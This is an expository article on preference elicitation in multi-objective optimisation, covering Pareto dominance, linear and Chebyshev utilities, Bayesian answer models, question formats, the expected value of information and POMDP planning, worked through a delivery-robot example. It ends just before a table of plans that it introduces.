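# Preference elicitation in multi-objective optimisation and the choice between asking and optimising

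## Objectives, Pareto fronts and unknown preferences

Multi-objective optimisation is the study of choices judged on several measures, where doing better on one usually means doing worse on another. A car designer wants low fuel use and high performance, and a dam operator wants to store water for farms without raising the risk of floods. Preference elicitation is the practice of finding out, usually by asking questions, how a particular person would trade such measures off. Optimisation can identify which results are achievable, but elicitation is needed to learn which of them the person wants. Testing a design may take a physical experiment or a day of simulation, and every question uses up a person's time and patience, so a designer with limited resources has to choose between asking and optimising.

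The decision maker is the person whose preferences count. An objective is any measured quantity. A policy is what the decision maker ends up with, which may be a design, a plan, or a rule that maps situations to actions. A policy's outcome vector lists the value it achieves on each objective. An evaluation is the costly experiment, simulation or training run that measures this vector.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

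Suppose a delivery robot has three driving policies with these test scores out of ten for speed and care: A = (10, 2), B = (7, 7) and C = (2, 10). One policy Pareto-dominates another when it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. B would dominate a fourth policy at (6, 6), so nobody who values speed and care would choose it over B. None of A, B and C dominates another, because switching between any two improves one score and lowers the other. The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcome vectors that no other achievable vector dominates, and here it consists of the vectors for A, B and C.

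Dominance can rule out options without any questions, assuming only that more of each objective is better. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) describe a traffic project with the city of Amsterdam in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*. They simulated two hours of rush hour ten times for each of 256 settings of the traffic controls in one of the city's busiest areas, and recorded eleven objectives, which measured delays and queue lengths in different directions and for different road users. Dominance eliminated 181 settings but could not rank the other 75, of which the city could use only one.

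### Utility, belief and regret

Choosing among undominated policies takes a utility function, which turns an outcome vector into one number expressing how much the decision maker likes it. The simplest kind is linear:

utility = w × speed + (1 − w) × care

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0.9, a point of speed counts nine times as much as a point of care. The designer does not know w, so they represent their belief as a probability distribution over the utility functions the decision maker might have. In this example, every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

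| Policy | (Speed, care) | Utility at weight w | Expected utility | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 2) | 2 + 8w | 6 | w above 5/8 |
| B | (7, 7) | 7 | 7 | w between 3/8 and 5/8 |
| C | (2, 10) | 10 − 8w | 6 | w below 3/8 |

A designer who must choose now picks B, which has the highest expected utility even though it is the decision maker's favourite for only a quarter of the possible weights. A designer who knew w would choose C for w below 3/8, where its utility falls from 10 to 7 and averages 8.5. They would choose A for w above 5/8, with the same average, and B in between, with a utility of 7. The overall average is 3/8 × 8.5 + 1/4 × 7 + 3/8 × 8.5 = 8.125. Complete knowledge of the preferences is therefore worth 8.125 − 7 = 1.125, which is the most that questions can achieve in this example, and one yes-or-no answer captures only part of it.

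Regret is how much less utility a choice gives than the best achievable one. Ungredda, Marchi and colleagues (2021), in *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, write it as U(f(x\*)) − U(f(x_p)), where f gives a policy's outcome vector, x\* is the possible policy the decision maker would like most, and x_p is the one they end up with. If w is 0.9, A has a utility of 9.2 and choosing B has a regret of 2.2. Averaged over all the weights, the regret of choosing B is again 1.125, because it is the same quantity expressed as a loss.

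### When the policy acts over time

A single regret figure suits a design that someone chooses once and then builds. If the robot is already delivering parcels while the designer is still learning, the better measure is cumulative regret, the sum of the regrets from every use of a policy. Ten deliveries with B at w = 0.9 give a cumulative regret of 22, which later deliveries cannot reduce.

The standard model of this problem is the bandit, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a reward, usually noisy, only for the option it picked. A Markov decision process adds states that can change. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each step. Reinforcement learning, of which bandits are a special case, is the search for a good policy in such a process when the agent does not know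 the probabilities or rewards in advance.

In a multi-objective Markov decision process the reward at each step is itself a vector, with one entry per objective. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define the value of a policy π as

V^π = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the reward vectors of successive steps, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. V^π is the policy's outcome vector, so dominance, fronts and utility functions apply to it unchanged.

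### What linear weights miss

Linear utility is popular partly because it is convenient. A weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums, so a designer who knows the weights can apply them to each step's reward and use ordinary single-objective methods. Linear utility is also sometimes correct, as in Roijers and colleagues' example of a mine that yields several minerals, where the weights are the market prices.

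The same survey uses the mine to show a limit of linear utility. One site yields only the first mineral, a second yields only the second, and a third yields both but less in total. The owner may want the third site in order to keep two sets of clients content, even though there may be no pair of prices at which it is the best. The same can happen with the robot if we replace B by a policy D = (5, 5). A is worse than D on care and C is worse on speed, so neither dominates D, and it is on the Pareto front. D's linear utility is 5 at every w. The better of A and C never falls below 6, which it reaches at w = 1/2, so no linear weight makes D the best choice. On a chart, D lies below the straight line from A to C, and weighted sums can only find policies on the outward-bulging edge of the front, called the convex hull.

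A decision maker might well want D all the same. Someone who judges a policy by its worst objective gives D a 5 and gives A and C a 2 each. The Chebyshev utility (also spelt Tchebycheff) generalises this idea. It takes an optimistic reference point p and penalises the largest weighted shortfall from it:

u(v) = −max_i w_i |p_i − v_i| − ε Σ_i w_i |p_i − v_i|

The second term, with a very small ε, ensures that improving any objective raises the score even when the worst shortfall stays the same. With p = (10, 10), equal weights and ε = 0.01, D scores −2.55 while A and C score −4.04. A scores highest when the weight on speed is above about 0.61, and C does when it is below about 0.39, so each of the three policies is now optimal for some weights. Roijers and colleagues credit Perny and Weng with the general result that this holds for every policy on the Pareto front under a Chebyshev utility.

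The drawback of a Chebyshev utility is that it does not add up over time. In an example from the survey, the reference point is (3, 3) and a policy earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0). Its total is (3, 3), which has a Chebyshev utility of 0, but scoring each step separately and adding the scores gives −3.03. Most standard methods for Markov decision processes build up a policy's value step by step, so they fail on this kind of utility.

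*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) discusses random policies at length as a way round this problem. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and C averages (6, 6), which dominates D. Linear weights can find A and C, so they miss nothing if coin-tossing is acceptable. But on any given day the robot is still either reckless or slow. The worst-objective utility of the average outcome is 6, while the average of the daily utilities is 2. Hayes and colleagues choose between these two measures according to how the person experiences the policy. A commuter with a flexible employer can live with the average over many journeys, whereas a patient undergoes one treatment and would probably object to a doctor who picked it at random. Linear weights therefore miss D, which is a real option for the patient.

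### Before, after or during optimisation

Preferences can enter at three points, and in reinforcement learning they usually go in first. An engineer combines the objectives into one reward, runs the optimiser, looks at the behaviour and adjusts the weights until it seems acceptable. If the weights happen to be right, this is the most efficient arrangement, since all the effort goes into one target. Hayes and colleagues call it a "semi-blind manual process". The engineer sees only the results of the few weightings they tried, and an acceptable result may be far from the best one. Behaviour also doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so doubling the reward for power output does not double the power. Hayes and colleagues point to two studies of the same wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used one hand-built reward and got acceptable results. The second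 tried several utility functions and found better policies.

Their other complaint is about who decides, since an engineer who fixes the weights for a reservoir makes a trade-off that belongs to a government. Letting the right person set the weights does not fully solve the problem, because people find it hard to value things in the abstract. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, a new train line would speed up a city's transport but spoil a beautiful view, and weighing the hypothetical loss of beauty against minutes saved is much harder than choosing between two actual plans. *Direct Preference-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization with Dueling Bandit* (2023) cites earlier work warning that preferences stated in advance may lead to faulty decisions.

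Asking after optimisation avoids these problems, because the optimiser produces the front and the decision maker picks from real alternatives. But the designer must compute the whole front to use one point on it. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) notes that the number of Pareto-optimal policies in a multi-objective Markov decision process can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Ungredda and colleagues observe that when evaluations take so much time or money that only a few dozen are possible, the search leaves gaps in the front, and the decision maker's favourite probably lies in one of them, even if every policy found is truly Pareto-optimal.

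The remaining possibility is to ask during the search and use the answers to steer it. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) does this on the grounds that finding the whole front takes too much searching when the decision maker needs only one solution. The decision maker can also see what is achievable and revise their preferences as the search proceeds. But they have to be available throughout, and they give their early answers knowing little about the options.

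Ungredda and colleagues tested asking a single question shortly before the end of the run. Their optimiser spent most of its budget mapping the front, then fitted a statistical model to each objective and used the models to predict a detailed front. A simulated decision maker picked a point on this predicted front. The program inferred Chebyshev weights from the pick and used them to choose its last one or two evaluations. On three test problems, the final policies were significantly better for the decision maker than those from a run with no question until the end. Some benefit remained when the simulated person had a linear utility and the program wrongly assumed a Chebyshev one. Asking earlier helped more when the predicted front was already accurate, and could do harm when the budget was very small. The simulated decision makers were formulas that never tired or made mistakes, so the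 experiments tested the timing of the question but not how well a person would answer it.

### Two things the designer may not know

The problem of timing arises because the designer does not fully know which outcome vectors are achievable or which of them the decision maker prefers. Burnat (2026) describes in *QUIVER* how a designer can waste effort by running too many evaluations and mapping in detail a part of the front that the decision maker does not care about, or by asking too many questions and locating the right part precisely but leaving it unexplored.

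In the robot example, suppose w is really 0.9 and the designer has evaluated only B and C. If the designer questions the decision maker until w is certain, B is still the better of the two and its regret is still 2.2. If the designer instead evaluates A without asking anything, A's expected utility is 6, so the designer stays with B. The designer switches to A and gains 2.2 in utility only after doing both.

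Averaged over all the weights, learning w when B and C are already known raises expected utility from 7 to 7.5625, because the designer can now switch to C when care matters most. Discovering A at (10, 2) without learning w does not raise expected utility, but discovering A once w is known adds another 0.5625. The value of an evaluation therefore depends on which questions the decision maker has already answered, so a rule for splitting a budget between evaluations and questions cannot value the two separately.

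Regret also depends on what it is measured against. Burnat compares each recommendation with the best point on the true Pareto front, which is possible because the test problems have known solutions. Other systems search a fixed pool of candidates and may measure regret against the best member of the pool. If a designer knows that w is 0.9, has only B and C in the pool, and chooses the better one, the regret is zero against the pool but 2.2 against the true front. Burnat therefore warns against comparing absolute regret figures across different kinds of optimiser.

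## Representing preferences and asking about them

A system that learns a decision maker's preferences has to store a belief about them and revise it after each answer. In the delivery-robot example, the only unknown is w, the weight on speed, and the belief starts as a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. To revise it by Bayes' rule, the system multiplies the old probability of each w by the chance that a person with that w would have given the answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Statisticians call the old distribution the prior and the new one the posterior.

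### One answer, step by step

Bayes' rule needs an answer model, which gives the probability of each reply for each possible utility function. People misread options and change their minds, so a realistic model has to allow for mistakes. Burnat uses the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

Pr(A preferred to C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[u(A) − u(C)]))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. The number β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and at a very large β the person almost never makes a mistake. For any β in between, mistakes are most common when the two options are nearly equal.

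Suppose the designer assumes β = 0.5 and asks whether the decision maker prefers A = (10, 2) or C = (2, 10), and the answer is A. The utility of A minus the utility of C is 16w − 8. The table shows the update for five values of w.

| w | u(A) − u(C) | Chance of answering "A" | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −6.4 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | −3.2 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
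| 0.7 | 3.2 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 6.4 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The average w rises from 0.5 to 0.70. If we repeat the calculation for every w between 0 and 1, A's expected utility rises from 6 to 7.63, C's falls from 6 to 4.37 and B's stays at 7. The designer therefore switches from B to A. An error-free answer would have ruled out every w below 0.5 and raised A's expected utility to 8. The noisy answer leaves some probability on the low weights, because even a person with w = 0.3 says "A" about one time in six.

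Zintgraf and colleagues use a probit model, which starts from a different picture of how mistakes arise. The person has only a blurred impression of each option, equal to its true utility plus a random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and names the option with the better impression. The resulting probability is

Pr(A preferred to C) = Φ([u(A) − u(C)] / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at about 2.4, the probit curve nearly coincides with the logistic curve for β = 0.5, except at the ends. When the gap is 8 points, the largest possible between A and C, the logistic model expects a mistake 1.8% of the time and the probit model 0.9%. A slip on an easy question therefore misleads a probit belief more.

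### Four ways to hold the belief

**Particles.** The table is a small example of a particle belief, a list of possible weights with a probability attached to each. Burnat's QUIVER holds 2,048 particles. After each answer it multiplies every particle's probability by the chance of that answer given the particle, as above. Over time a few particles end up with almost all the probability. Burnat monitors this with the effective sample size, 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. In the table it falls from 5 to 3.3, and two more identical answers would bring it down to 2.2. When it drops below half the number of particles, QUIVER draws a new list from the old one in proportion to the probabilities and makes all the entries equally likely. Probable weights then appear several times and improbable ones disappear. Copying creates no new weights, so if early mistakes have emptied the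 region that contains the true w, later answers cannot refill it.

Particles work with any utility formula that has a few parameters. Burnat points out that QUIVER could switch from linear to Chebyshev utility and keep the same particle method. But every particle uses the chosen formula, so the belief cannot represent a preference that the formula excludes.

**Gaussian processes.** Zintgraf and colleagues do not assume a formula for utility. They use a Gaussian process, which gives the utility of every possible outcome vector a normal distribution. The mean is the current estimate and the variance measures the uncertainty. A function called the kernel makes nearby vectors have similar utilities. When the decision maker prefers A to C, the estimates for A and its neighbours go up and those for C and its neighbours go down. B is equally far from A and C, so if the process starts with the same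 estimate for every vector, the estimate for B does not change. With enough answers, a Gaussian process can give the highest utility to D = (5, 5), which no linear utility can. Combining the probit model with a Gaussian process gives a posterior with no closed form, so Zintgraf and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the posterior's peak.

Because of this flexibility, each answer gives information mostly about nearby outcomes, so the system may need many answers. Zintgraf and colleagues reduce the number by building in monotonicity, the assumption that more of each objective is better. They first replace the neutral starting estimate with a linear one that weights all objectives equally. In the robot example, this gives A, B and C the values 6, 7 and 6, the same as their expected utilities under the uniform belief. They then add virtual comparisons,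 which are invented answers that the person never sees. In these, each policy shown to the person loses to the ideal point, which combines the best value of every objective, and beats the nadir point, which combines the worst. For the robot, these points are (10, 10) and (2, 2). The virtual comparisons make the process less likely to learn a utility that falls as objectives improve, but do not rule this out between the two extremes.

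**Consistent sets.** A designer can also discard probabilities and keep every utility function that agrees with all the answers. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) takes this approach and explicitly assumes that the person has one true utility function and never answers wrongly. "A over C" then means that w is at least 1/2, and a further answer, "B over A", means that w is at most 5/8. B is the best policy everywhere in that range, so the designer can stop asking and guarantee the best choice without knowing w exactly.

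A single wrong answer breaks the guarantee. A person with w = 0.7 has a 17% chance of saying "C over A", which permanently rules out the true weight. If they later prefer A to B, no weight fits both answers, and the empty set gives no way to tell which answer was wrong.

*Efficient pairwise preference elicitation allowing for indifference* (2017) makes consistent sets somewhat less strict by letting people say that two options are about equal. It treats this answer as a utility difference below a personal threshold. With a threshold of 1, "about equal" for A and C puts w between 0.4375 and 0.5625, which removes seven-eighths of the original range. "About equal" can therefore be more informative than a clear choice, as long as the designer has the right threshold for that person.

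**Point estimates.** The method that takes the least computation keeps only the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that make the answers most probable. This is reasonable when there are thousands of comparisons. But after the single answer "A over C", the estimate of w is exactly 1, because the probability of that answer keeps rising with w. The designer would conclude from one question that the decision maker does not care about safety at all. A point estimate also doesn't record its own uncertainty, so the designer cannot use it to choose the question that would reduce that uncertainty most.

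None of this helps much if more of an objective is not always better. Someone may like a careful robot up to 7 out of 10 and dislike one that waits for minutes at every kerb. A weighted sum with positive weights cannot express that preference, but a Gaussian process can if the designer leaves out the virtual comparisons and the linear starting estimate. However, removing dominated policies beforehand also assumes that more is always better. The policy at (6, 6), which B dominates, might be what this person wants, and asking about the Pareto front later would not recover it. It is safer to redefine the objective before optimisation starts, for example as closeness to a care level of 7.

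### Pairs, rankings and clusters

Most systems ask for comparisons because people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences. Zintgraf and colleagues give the example of liking a film "0.4 much", and cite evidence that such scores change with mood and even the weather, whereas comparisons are more stable. The simplest comparison is between two options. Usually the next question pairs the winner with a new option, so two options that lost early may never be compared with each other.

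In the ranking format, the person sorts each new option into a growing list. The system converts the list into comparisons between neighbours, so nine comparisons are enough to give a complete order of ten options. In the clustering format, the person picks the best option and divides the others into groups such as good and poor. With four good options and five poor ones, the best is preferred to each good one and each good one to each poor one, which makes 24 comparisons. The top-rank format asks the person to order only the best few options.

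The Plackett-Luce model instead gives the whole ranking a probability. It treats the ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best option, then the best of the remainder, and so on, and each choice has a logistic probability. For w = 0.7 and β = 0.5, A comes first with probability 0.51 and B then beats C with probability 0.79, so the order A, B, C has probability of about 0.40.

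Zintgraf and colleagues first compared the formats using simulated decision makers, averaging 100 runs for each condition. Each decision maker's utility was a weighted sum of randomly shaped, increasing curves over five objectives. Monotonicity helped in every form. The linear starting estimate gave a large early gain, but keeping it throughout eventually produced worse results than a neutral start. The best combination used the linear estimate for only the first five questions and virtual comparisons throughout.

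Pairwise comparison did worst of the four formats, especially when the answers were noisy. Ranking was generally best, though with a lot of noise it was not significantly better than clustering or top-rank. Zintgraf and colleagues attribute this to a better picture of the whole utility function, which helps the system choose the next option to show. But they plotted the results against the number of questions, and sorting a tenth option into a list counted as one question, the same as choosing between two options. The simulated person also formed a new impression of every listed option in each round, so ranking supplied more evidence per question.

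Their trial with people, unlike the simulations, compared the question formats over equal time. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, chose among job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. Each worker had one minute per format, enough for about 15 pair questions or 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions. All three formats reached similar utility, so the advantage of ranking in the simulations did not reappear. Slightly more workers found ranking too much effort, and workers most often felt understood by the system that asked about pairs. Yet they most often preferred ranking for a real tool, and least often clustering. The workers answered on behalf of a described persona so that the researchers could score the results against a known utility function. The trial therefore measured how well people apply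 preferences that someone has explained to them, which is probably easier than working out their own.

Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam used pairwise comparisons and ranking to choose among the 75 undominated traffic settings according to their own preferences. They had no time limit and stopped when they were satisfied.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Format used first | Pairs | Ranking |
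| Pairs | 22 questions, 4 min 6 s | 20 questions, 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking | 8 questions, 1 min 43 s | 12 questions, 6 min 14 s |
| Preferred format | Ranking | Ranking |

Ranking took about half as many questions as pairwise comparison, but each expert spent longer on whichever format came first, so the times are weak evidence of which format is faster. The two experts arrived at the same setting with ranking but at different settings with pairwise comparison. Their agreement is encouraging for ranking if they wanted the same thing, but their true utilities were unknown and two experts are a small sample.

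### Adjustments and bounds

A comparison reveals which option is better but not by how much. An indifference adjustment asks the person to change one objective until two options are equally good. For a linear utility, Burnat models the reported change δ in objective k as

δ = [u(A) − u(C)] / w_k + error

where w_k is the weight on that objective and the error follows a normal distribution. In the robot example the designer could ask how much faster C would have to be to match A. A person with w = 0.7 should say 3.2 / 0.7, or about 4.6 points. The designer can turn this round and recover w as 8 / (16 − δ). A reply of 4 gives 0.67 and a reply of 5 gives 0.73, so even a rough answer fixes w far more tightly than "A over C" does.

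The question works badly for someone with w = 0.3. They prefer C, but they would have to remove 10.7 points of speed to make it as bad as A, and C has only 2. The designer would have to ask about care instead, where the answer is a reduction of 4.6 points. So a sensible choice of which objective to adjust depends on the preferences the designer is trying to learn.

Haidinger, Burnat and colleagues (2025) measured the extra burden of adjustments in *How much harder are indifference adjustments?*, an experiment with 83 roofing professionals. According to Burnat, adjustments took only about 15% more response time and cognitive effort than pair comparisons. If that holds generally, the heavy reliance on pairs is hard to justify, since an adjustment can give much more information. But the experiment covered only one trade, and low effort does not guarantee accurate answers. Burnat's simulations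 take the 15% from the experiment but assume, without citing a measurement, a slightly larger error for adjustments (0.18 against 0.15 for pairs). Zintgraf and colleagues considered a method that asks people how strongly they prefer one option, but left it out because they thought preferences naturally come as an order and feared that a numerical scale would misrepresent them.

Doctors and engineers often think in limits. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiation treatment for cervical cancer. A clinician may hope to cover more than 95% of the tumour and refuse to go below 90%, while keeping the dose to the bladder under a fixed maximum. The system shows a few treatment plans, and the clinician moves one bound in response. The system then ranks the displayed plans by their distance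 from the new bound and updates its belief about the weights with a Plackett-Luce model, as if the clinician had stated that ranking. This lets experts express preferences in a format they already use, but the inferred ranking is a weak point because someone who moves a bound has not said that they like the plans nearest to it best.

### Free text and ParetoChat

Ordinary language is the format that takes the least effort from the user. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a system in which a language model turns free-text requests into settings for an optimiser. In one demonstration, the objectives are delivery cost and delivery time. The user asks for a balance, which the language model turns into equal weights, and the optimiser returns a plan costing 9,000 euros with an average time of 36 minutes. The user then asks for something around 30 minutes. The language model sets this as a target,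 and the optimiser finds a plan at 25,000 euros and 34 minutes. When the user complains about the cost and asks for something in between, the language model sets a pair of limits on each objective, and the optimiser finds a plan at 14,000 euros and 35 minutes. A 30-minute plan did exist, at 100,000 euros. The user might well have rejected it, but they were never shown it and so could not make that choice.

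ParetoChat keeps the conversation and the earlier solutions, and the language model uses them to interpret each new request. It has no probability distribution over weights. Ceyhan contrasts this with LILO, a system that converts free text into pairwise comparisons and fits a Gaussian process to them, so it keeps an explicit measure of uncertainty.

In Ceyhan's simulations, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as the decision maker, and no humans took part. The model had no direct access to its own value function, but it could look up a score for each solution it was shown and base its next request on that score. Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with two established methods on four classes of problem, with 30 runs for each combination. In the reference-point method, the decision maker states target levels for the objectives. In NIMBUS, they say which objectives should improve and which may get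 worse.

With ParetoChat, the simulated decision maker looked at about 5 to 7 solutions on average, against 9 to 25 with the other methods. The number of requests was similar, and much of the difference arises because ParetoChat returns one solution per request while the others can return several. Ceyhan measured the quality of the final choice by its value gap, which is 0% for the best point on the Pareto front and 100% for the worst. ParetoChat had the smallest average gap, 0.8%, on a two-objective knapsack problem (choosing which items to pack under a weight limit) with a linear value function. With a nonlinear value function it had the largest gap on all four problem classes, for example 3.3% against 0.7% for the reference-point method on the three-objective knapsack. On the same knapsack with a linear value function, an instruction to carry out at least 15 rounds cut ParetoChat's gap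 from 4.2% to 1.7% and increased the number of runs that found the best solution from 1 to 9, but more than doubled the software's running time.

These results show that free text can steer an optimiser. They are weaker evidence about people, who do not receive an exact score for every option they see. The same language model also wrote and interpreted the requests, which may have made misunderstandings rarer than with human users.

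A misunderstanding occurred when Ceyhan applied ParetoChat to past courier assignments at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. The user asked repeatedly for the lowest possible delivery delay. ParetoChat set the weight on delay to 0.8, 0.8 and then 0.9, which gave total delays of 288, 288 and 285 minutes. The settings matched the request only when the user named the lexicographic method, which puts one objective strictly first. The delay was still 285 minutes, so the earlier weights had done little harm, but the user had no way of knowing that. Ceyhan's remedy is to display the settings so that the user can correct them, though the user must understand what they mean.

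### When people do not fit the model

**Errors and indecision.** The logistic model gives a 50% chance of each answer when two options have equal utility. The decision maker may be content with either option or unable to decide. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) aims to separate indifference from indecisiveness, and *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a test proposed by Danan and Ziegelmeyer. Someone who would pay a small price to postpone the choice is undecided, since an indifferent person would gain nothing by waiting. The designer learns something about w from an indifferent person, but may need to give an undecided one more time or a clearer description of the options.

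How long someone takes to answer is another clue to their preferences. People tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly better, so a slow choice of A over C suggests that w is only just above 0.5. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) uses response times alongside the choices. Its participants answered 30 questions about pairs of real mobile phone contracts, each described by six criteria such as the monthly fee and the data allowance.

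**The wording of the question.** QUIVER uses Bayes' rule to combine pair comparisons and indifference adjustments in one belief, which works only if both come from the same underlying preferences. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* describes preference reversals, in which people favour one option when asked one way and the other when asked another way. It reports that researchers disagree about the explanation but no longer about whether the effect exists. Choosing between two options and adjusting one to match the other are different mental tasks, so a designer who mixes them may be averaging two sets of preferences. Adding random noise to the model does not solve this, because the errors all go in the same direction.

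**Fatigue.** Burnat warns that tired people may take longer and answer less accurately, but simulates only the first effect. In the robot example, if fatigue halves β to 0.25, the answer "A over C" should raise the average w only to 0.64 and A's expected utility to 7.12, barely above B's 7. A designer who still assumes β = 0.5 computes 7.63 and is much too confident in A. Keeping β fixed through a long session therefore gives the last answers more weight than their accuracy justifies.

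Ceyhan cites observations by Korhonen and Wallenius, from experience and experiments with people, that decision makers return to options they had rejected and discover preferences they did not have at the start. Their final choice can depend on where they began and which options they saw along the way. The update in the table assumes instead that w never changes. Suppose the decision maker says "A over C" three times, reconsiders, and then says "C over A" three times. Starting from the same five weights, the posterior puts 74% of its probability on w = 0.5, so the designer confidently chooses B, although the person may never have held that weight. It would be better to reduce the influence of old answers than to treat the new ones as more noise. Chen and colleagues let users revise their bounds at any time, but their formula for the bounds treats every revision as an equally weighted, noisy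 reading of one fixed ideal, so it averages a real change of mind with the view it replaced.

**The wrong family of utility functions.** A decision maker who judges each policy by its worst objective prefers D = (5, 5) to both A and C. If the designer assumes linear utility, preferring D to A requires w < 3/8, and preferring D to C requires w > 5/8. The set of weights consistent with both answers is empty, which at least alerts a designer who tracks that set. A particle belief treats the conflict as noise and settles around w = 0.5. No linear weight ranks D first, so a designer choosing among these three policies recommends A or C, both of which the decision maker has just rejected. Checking the model's fit would reveal the problem, because even the best-fitting weight gives each of the decision maker's answers only a 38% chance.

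**A missing objective.** Suppose that w is 0.7 but A is so loud that it loses 4 points of utility for the decision maker. A is now worth 3.6 to them and C is worth 4.4, so they choose C. The designer did not measure noise and concludes that the person cares mostly about safety. More questions about A and C only strengthen this mistake, and the system will steer away from a quiet, fast robot that would suit the person well. The answers to pair questions can still look perfectly consistent, so checking the model's fit does not help. In free text, the person could complain about the noise. But ParetoChat works only with the objectives that someone has configured, and Ceyhan acknowledges that it does not systematically detect hidden ones. To act on the complaint, the designer would have to add noise as an objective and measure it for the policies already tested.

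## Valuing a question by how much it improves the decision

A question helps the designer only if some answer to it would change their choice of policy. An answer that greatly narrows the belief about w is still worthless if B was the best choice before and remains so afterwards. The expected value of information (EVOI) measures a question's usefulness as the expected rise in the utility of the best choice after an answer. EVOI has the same units as utility, so the designer can compare it directly with the utility lost by asking.

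### Calculating EVOI

The designer starts with the highest expected utility available under the current belief. For each possible answer, they update the belief and find the highest expected utility again. They then average these new values, weighting each by the probability of its answer, and subtract the original value:

EVOI(q) = Σ_r Pr(r) max_x E[u(x) | r] − max_x E[u(x)]

Here q is the question, r is an answer and x is a policy.

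In the delivery robot example, assume a uniform belief about w and a decision maker who never makes a mistake. Without any questions, the designer chooses B, which has a utility of 7. If the designer asks "A or C?", the answer "A" raises A's expected utility to 8, so the designer switches to A. The answer "C" does the same for C. The expected utility after the question is therefore 8, which gives an EVOI of 1.0, compared with 1.125 for complete knowledge of w.

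If the designer instead asks "A or B?", the decision maker will answer "A" when w is above 5/8, which has a probability of 3/8. A's expected utility is then 8.5. If they answer "B", w lies between 0 and 5/8 and averages 5/16. B is still worth 7, but C is now worth 10 − 8 × 5/16 = 7.5, so the designer should recommend C, even though it wasn't one of the two options in the question. The expected utility after asking is 3/8 × 8.5 + 5/8 × 7.5 = 7.875, so the EVOI is 7.875 − 7 = 0.875.

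These two values are close, but they differ much more when answers can be wrong. Under the logistic answer model with β = 0.5, the EVOI of "A or C?" falls from 1.0 to 0.63, while that of "A or B?" falls from 0.875 to 0.14. A beats B by 3 points at most, so even someone who strongly favours speed often gives the wrong answer. The answer "B" is also now too weak as evidence to justify switching to C.

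*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) traces this approach to Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000). They asked the question with the highest EVOI, updated their belief and repeated. This rule is myopic because it values each question as if it were the last.

### When to stop asking

A myopic designer keeps asking as long as the best available question has an EVOI greater than its cost. In Boutilier's account, the cost can include the mental effort of answering, the time it takes and any computation involved. The designer has to express all of this on the utility scale, so a cost of 0.3 means they would accept a policy 0.3 points worse to spare the decision maker one question.

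With that penalty per question, "A or C?" is clearly worth asking. Suppose the answer is "A", so that w is between 1/2 and 1 and A has an expected utility of 8. Asking "A or B?" next has a 3/4 chance of confirming A, with an expected utility of 8.5, and a 1/4 chance of switching the designer to B, with a utility of 7. The average is 8.125, a gain of only 0.125, so the designer should stop after one question. If the robot's policy will be used for many deliveries, the gain applies to each of them, and a second question may be worthwhile.

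With β = 0.5 the best follow-up is to ask "A or C?" again, because a second "A" makes a mistake much less likely. The calculated value of asking again is 0.24, still below the cost. The real value is probably lower, because the calculation assumes that the two mistakes are independent, and someone who hears the same question twice may just repeat their first answer.

If the model of the person is right, the stopping rule can stop too early but never too late. When a question's EVOI exceeds its cost, asking it and then stopping is better than stopping now. But when no single question passes this test, a series of questions might still be worth its total cost. The value of complete knowledge rules this out in some cases. After the error-free answer "A over C", for example, knowing w exactly would add only 0.125, which is less than the 0.3 cost of a single question, so no series of questions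 is worth asking.

### Planning a whole series of questions

Boutilier replaces the myopic rule with a plan for the entire conversation, which he formulates as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot see the state and has to act on a belief about it. The hidden state here is the decision maker's utility function, which never changes. The agent can ask a question, which costs something and changes its belief, or choose a policy, which ends the process. If P is the current belief and P_r is the belief after answer r, the value of P is

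V(P) = max { max_x E_P[u(x)], max_q [ −c(q) + γ Σ_r Pr(r | q, P) V(P_r) ] }

where c(q) is the cost of question q and γ is the discount factor. The left-hand term is the value of deciding now. The right-hand term is the value of asking the best question and then continuing in the best way, which may mean asking more. An equation of this kind, which defines a value in terms of later values, is called a Bellman equation.

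The robot example is small enough to solve by hand, with γ = 1 and error-free answers. After the answer "A over C", deciding now yields 8 and asking again yields 8.125 − 0.3 = 7.825, so the value of this belief is 8. The value of starting with "A or C?" is therefore 8 − 0.3 = 7.7. The table compares the main plans under two different deductions per question.
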